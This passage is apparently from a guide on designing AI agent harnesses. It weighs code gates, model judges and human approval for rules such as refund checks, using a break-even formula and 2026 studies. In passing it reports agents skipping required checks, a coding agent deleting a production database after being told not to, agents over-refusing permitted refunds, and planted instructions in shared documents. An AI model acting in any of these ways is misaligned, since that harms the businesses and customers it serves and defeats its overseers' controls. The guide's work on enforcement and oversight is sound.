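The remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Code can approve routine actions and block forbidden ones, leaving a person to decide only the rare cases with serious consequences. For refunds, the gate could approve any amount within the limit once the entitlement check passes, and send larger amounts to a manager with the policy and the result of the check.

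Some evidence suggests that people look more closely at bigger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject many plans because they want a different approach rather than because they see a danger, but even then they usually have to read the plan first.

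## When is an enforced step worth its rigidity?

A developer should enforce a step when skipping it would do more harm than enforcing it. For a frequent action such as a refund, the developer can compare the two using logs and a few estimates. When the harm is rare and irreversible, that comparison is unreliable, and the developer should consider the worst outcome instead of the average one.

### Can code decide the rule?

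A coded gate needs a rule that ordinary software can apply to the proposed action and the facts on record, such as "No refund above $500 without a manager's approval" rather than "Treat customers fairly." Software can check the refund rule because the amount is in the tool call and the approval is in a database.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a general version of this point for a model that can produce any text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. This is because a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm, and any such algorithm could serve as the guard. The proof doesn't show how often an imperfect guard makes mistakes, so one may still be useful.

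In business, a rule more often fails this test because nobody has defined it precisely or recorded the fact it depends on. *AgentPolicyForge* uses ten kinds of rule that code can check, including time windows, spending limits, access to one's own records and approval by two people. Code can enforce even these only if someone has written the check and the necessary facts are available before the action.

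Developers can sometimes split a vague rule into a part for code and a part for people. If the rule is "Refund only customers who lost service", code can check the outage log for a failure in the customer's area. A person then needs to handle only the customers who dispute the log.

If code can't decide any useful part of the rule, a model judge is the next option, but it may do no better than the prompt. The researchers behind *AgentPolicyForge*, who work at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, compared several judges with an agent that simply had the policy in its prompt:

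| Who applied the policy | Episodes with a violation, when the request invited one | Episodes with a refusal or block, when the request was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, the agent itself | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna as judge | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge, trained on similar cases | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Two of the three judges did better than the prompted agent on both measures, but the third, GPT-6-Luna, did worse on both. The judges reviewed calls from an agent that hadn't seen the policy, so the test doesn't show how well a prompt and a judge work together. A company should try a judge on its own cases before paying for it.

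A judge also needs a clear rule. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 22 decision models, which vendors offer for this kind of classification, on each rule with and without examples and counterexamples. Making the boundaries explicit in this way improved detection and reduced false alarms. A refund rule, for instance, might include the example of a customer who couldn't log in for two days and the counterexample of one who forgot their password.

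### What does a skipped step cost?

The cost of a skipped check is usually less than the refund. Suppose the average refund is $200 and a fifth of the customers who ask for one aren't entitled to it. If the agent skips the check at random, four skips in five do no harm, and the average loss per skip is $40.

The loss also depends on whether the company can undo the mistake. If staff find the unchecked refunds and recover 80% of the money, the average loss falls to $8. But many violations cause no error, as the airline tests showed, so staff may not notice them, and the company then loses the full amount even if the money was recoverable.

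Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) recommends reversibility as a criterion for which actions need a boundary. It suggests that the harness ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, such as calls to outside systems. It also advises developers to give each of these actions its own tool. A general command line passes the harness only a string of text, while a refund tool passes an order number and an amount that code can check.

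An enforced step is more worthwhile for frequent actions, because a gate takes about as much work to maintain for ten refunds a month as for ten thousand. Varied requests weaken the case for it, since each unusual kind can require another exception, and a missing exception blocks legitimate requests. A gate on one action usually handles variety better than a fixed workflow because it doesn't constrain the rest of the conversation.

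### The break-even rule

These considerations fit into one inequality. Enforcing a step pays when

(p − q) · L > c + f · B + M / N

The left side is the average loss that enforcement prevents per case, and the right side is what enforcement costs per case. The values below are invented for a refund gate:

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Skip rate when the step is only prompted | 2% |
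| q | Skip rate when the step is enforced | 0 |
| L | Average loss per skip | $40 |
| c | Running cost per case | $0.001 |
| f | Share of cases with a false block | 0.5% |
| B | Cost of a false block | $6 |
| M | Upkeep per month | $1,500 |
| N | Cases per month | 10,000 |

The gate prevents an average loss of 2% × $40 = $0.80 per refund. It costs $0.001 to run, plus $0.03 in false blocks and $0.15 in upkeep, for a total of $0.181. The company saves about 62 cents per refund, or roughly $6,200 a month. The gate would break even at a skip rate of $0.181 / $40, or about 0.45%.

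The running cost hardly affects the result. Upkeep matters much more, and the gate would lose money with fewer than about 1,950 refunds a month. It could falsely block nearly 11% of refunds and still break even. But if staff could recover 80% of the losses later, the gate would prevent only $0.16 of loss per refund, slightly less than it costs.

Maintaining an enforced rule includes testing it and updating it when the policy changes. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool use, recommends test scenarios written by someone other than the rule's author. It also recommends mutation tests, in which a developer deliberately breaks a rule to see whether the tests detect the error.

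#### Would human approval pay?

If the company has no gate, paying a person $2 to check each refund costs more than it saves. Even a person who catches every mistake prevents only $0.80 of loss per refund.

Requiring approval only for large refunds could save more than it costs. If these refunds average $750 and a fifth of the customers still aren't entitled to them, the average loss per skip is $150. With a 2% skip rate, a perfect reviewer would prevent an average of $3 in losses per approval, and each approval costs $2. A reviewer who missed half of the mistakes would prevent only $1.50, so the approval would lose money. The Claude Code test showed that reviewers can miss far more than half.

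If a gate already catches missing checks, the remaining skip rate is close to zero, so approval is worth requiring only if it catches enough other mistakes, such as a misjudged complaint. Developers should recalculate p whenever they add another layer of protection.

#### Estimating the skip rate

The skip rate should come from ordinary traffic, not from tests designed to provoke violations, but difficult customers may still account for much of the loss. Suppose that 1% of customers push for a refund they shouldn't get, and that the agent pays 14% of them, about the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 broke the rules in *AgentPolicyForge*. Only 0.14% of all cases would then end in a wrong payment, which is below the break-even rate. But the $40 figure doesn't apply to these cases, because it assumes that the agent skips checks at random, and these customers are trying to cause the skip. Each wrong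 payment would cost the full $200, so the average loss would be $0.28 per case, which is enough on its own to justify the gate.

#### Counting false blocks

The false-block rate in the formula should include only the extra refusals that enforcement causes, because a prompted agent also turns away legitimate requests. In the table above, Claude Sonnet 5 did this in about 9% of the permitted cases with the policy in its prompt, and in none without it. An accurate gate might reduce refusals if it lets the developer remove a confusing rule from the prompt, though the test didn't examine this.

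Besides wasting customers' time, false blocks can lead developers to turn off the protection entirely. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that this happened in field testing, where overly restrictive policies also made agents much less useful. Once the protection is off, the skip rate returns to its prompted level, and the company has wasted the money it spent on the gate.

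### When the average misleads

Suppose an agent can delete customer data, and a wrong deletion would cost the company $500,000. If this happens once in ten million cases, the average loss is five cents per case, so a gate with the costs above would fail the break-even test. But at 10,000 cases a month, the company would have about a 1.2% chance each year of losing $500,000. If that loss would bankrupt the company, the small savings from leaving out the gate wouldn't make up for the risk, because the company might not survive to collect them.

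The company also couldn't know that the rate was so low. After 10,000 cases without a wrong deletion, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three, which would mean an average loss of $150 per case. To show that the rate was below break-even, the company would need about 8.3 million clean cases, which would take 69 years.

A new model version or an instruction planted in a shared document could also cause the same wrong action in many conversations on one day. Some failures harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as patients whose records a clinic releases without their consent.

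For harm of this kind, developers should ask whether the company and the people affected could bear the worst outcome. If they couldn't, the action needs a gate if code can check the rule, and a person's approval if it can't. *From Alignment to Access Control* describes a coding agent that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, after being clearly told not to make any changes. Ordinary access permissions could have easily prevented this, since an agent that isn't supposed to change the database doesn't need permission to delete it.

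Blocking an action can itself cause irreversible harm. A hospital normally lets only certain doctors open a patient's chart, but an emergency doctor without access may need it to save the patient's life. *From Alignment to Access Control* describes the standard solution, a "break-the-glass" rule that allows an exception in specific circumstances. A company could similarly let a manager override the refund gate and record who did it and why.

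### What published guidance recommends

Anthropic's June 2026 guide to Claude Code sorts instructions by purpose. Facts that the agent should always know, such as how a project is organised, go in the main instruction file. A procedure such as a release checklist goes in a skill, and a rule about certain files can be set to load only when the agent reads one of them. Only rules that have to hold go in hooks or permissions. For rules that apply to a whole organisation, the guide recommends administrator-controlled settings that individual users can't override.

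*From Alignment to Access Control*, by Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM Research, asks two questions instead: how precisely a policy is defined, and how firmly a mechanism can enforce it. The answers produce four main combinations:

- A precise policy with deterministic enforcement, such as a filter for a list of forbidden words, is the best case.
- A vague policy with enforcement by a model, such as a classifier for hateful speech, is acceptable because nothing firmer exists.
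- A precise policy that relies on a prompt, although code could enforce it, is a mistake.
- Breaking a complex instruction into small parts, then checking and if necessary repeating each one, falls in between. IBM makes one of the tools that the paper cites for this.

Baracaldo and Anthropic agree that a prompt isn't enough for a precise rule that must hold, but they differ on precise rules that matter less. Baracaldo recommends firm enforcement whenever the policy's definition allows it, while Anthropic reserves it for behaviour that has to be reliable. For example, code could enforce a rule that dates in replies must put the day before the month, so on Baracaldo's chart a prompt is the wrong choice. But if a customer can easily understand a date in the other order, breaking the rule does almost no harm, and under the break-even rule the instruction would stay in the prompt unless enforcement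 had almost no drawbacks.

Neither source considers frequency or upkeep, so a developer who follows only their advice may build gates that aren't worth the effort. Anthropic's advice on procedures also needs a qualification, because an agent chooses whether to open a skill, and in the coding tests it often didn't. If one step of a release checklist must happen every time, that step needs a hook even if the rest of the checklist is in a skill.

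### The case for removing structure

Developers who have removed parts of their harnesses make a serious argument against enforcement: as models improve, they skip fewer steps, so p falls but upkeep doesn't. In a post about long-running coding agents, an engineer at Anthropic writes that every part of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own." That assumption may be wrong from the start or become outdated when a new model is released.

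One such assumption held for only one model version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early when it was close to its context limit, so Anthropic's harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the problem disappeared when the same harness was used with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic later called the resets "dead weight".

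Steps that force a model to read something can also stop being useful. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, from April 2026, Claude Code used to insert a reminder of the agent's to-do list every five turns because the agent kept forgetting its tasks. Later models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even when they had found a reason to change it. An early internal version also retrieved pieces of the project's code and put them in the context before each response. Anthropic replaced this with a search tool, partly because the retrieval system took work to set up and could break in some environments. The post gives no measurements for either change.

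Some prompted rules have also been dropped for newer models. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One deleted passage told the agent to write no comments in code by default, which was wrong for projects that needed them. The new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code. But coding tests mainly show whether programs work, so they might not detect that an agent had started skipping a step that doesn't affect the program.

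The most dramatic account comes from outside Anthropic. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, from December 2025, describes an internal agent that turns employees' questions into database queries. Its developers had surrounded it with validation and specialised tools, and each new model forced them to readjust these. They then replaced a set of 17 tools with two, one for running commands in an isolated environment and one for running queries:

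| Measure | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |

The new agent succeeded on only one more question than the old one. The gain in speed is more convincing, because the new agent was still about 2.6 times as fast on the other four questions. Vercel adds that the new agent worked only because the company's data was already clearly documented.

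These companies sell models or agent tools, so they all benefit if developers trust models with more. A bigger problem is that most of what they removed was there to help the agent do its job. None of the accounts describes removing a gate on spending money or deleting data. A more capable model can find the right database table without help, but that doesn't show that it should pay a $1,200 refund without approval. Capable models also still break rules. On the airline tasks, gpt-5.2 still attempted changes that the gates had to block.

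The same companies keep firmer controls where mistakes would be serious. Anthropic says dedicated tools can still be worthwhile for certain high-stakes actions. According to a transcript that the developer Simon Willison published in July 2026, people still review critical changes to Claude Code by hand, while the team relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers.

### When to retire a gate

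A gate's log provides the evidence for keeping or removing the gate. For each block, the log should record the case, the proposed call, the rule that applied and any reviewer's verdict. *From Alignment to Access Control* recommends standard codes for each kind of violation, which would make the records easier to compare across agents.

The share of cases with at least one correct block estimates p, the rate at which the agent would have skipped the step. Developers should count cases rather than blocks, because an agent may repeat the same blocked refund several times. They should also leave the instruction in the prompt while they measure, because without it the agent will skip the step more often than it would with the instruction alone and no gate.

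In the invented example, the gate breaks even at about 45 correct blocks a month. With a 2% skip rate, it makes about 200. Suppose the company switches to a better model and that number falls to 20. The gate now prevents $0.08 of loss per refund and costs $0.181, so the company should consider retiring it. But if the rule hasn't changed in a year and maintenance has fallen to $300 a month, the gate costs only $0.061 per refund and should stay. In both cases, the company should ignore the money it has already spent on building the gate.

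A falling number of blocks can also mean that the gate has broken, so the developer should send it a forbidden test request before drawing any conclusion. The developer can't use the log to justify removing a gate against irreversible harm, because even years without a block wouldn't show that the risk was low enough.

Developers should remove controls one at a time so they can tell which ones are still needed. An engineer at Anthropic first cut his coding harness back drastically, but it performed worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and checked the result. With Claude Opus 4.6, he could drop the rule that the agent work on one feature at a time. He kept a separate agent that tested the program, but ran it only at the end instead of after every stage. That agent still found serious gaps in a music program, including a record button that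 switched on and off without recording anything. He concluded that such a tester is worth its cost only for tasks beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

Each new model is a reason to repeat the measurement, since the result may support removing a gate or restoring one. A new model may skip fewer steps overall but more of one particular kind, and if a gate for that kind of step was removed earlier, it should be restored.

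### Sorting the refund agent's instructions

When a gate enforces one of the refund agent's rules, the prompt should still state that rule briefly, since an agent that knows the rule will waste fewer attempts. Once the refund tool has a gate, adding another condition takes little work, so even a less valuable rule can pass the break-even test.

| Instruction | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
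| Be polite and explain the decision | Prompt | Code can't judge it, and one poor reply does little harm |
| Don't promise a refund before it goes through | Prompt | Promises take too many forms for simple code, and staff can correct most of them |
| Know the current refund policy | Forced read | The agent needs it in every refund case, and it is short |
| Check entitlement before paying | Gate | The result is on record, and a wrong payment is easy to miss |
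| Offer an extension and then a credit before a refund | Gate | The refund tool can require a record that the customer declined both |
| Pay no more than $500 without approval | Gate | Code can compare the amount with the limit and look for the approval |
| Add a note to the customer's file | Gate on finishing | Code can check for the note, or the refund tool can write it |
| Approve a refund above $500 | Person | These cases are rare, and each mistake is expensive |
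| Decide a disputed outage or a request for an exception | Person | The facts aren't on record, and the decision requires judgement |
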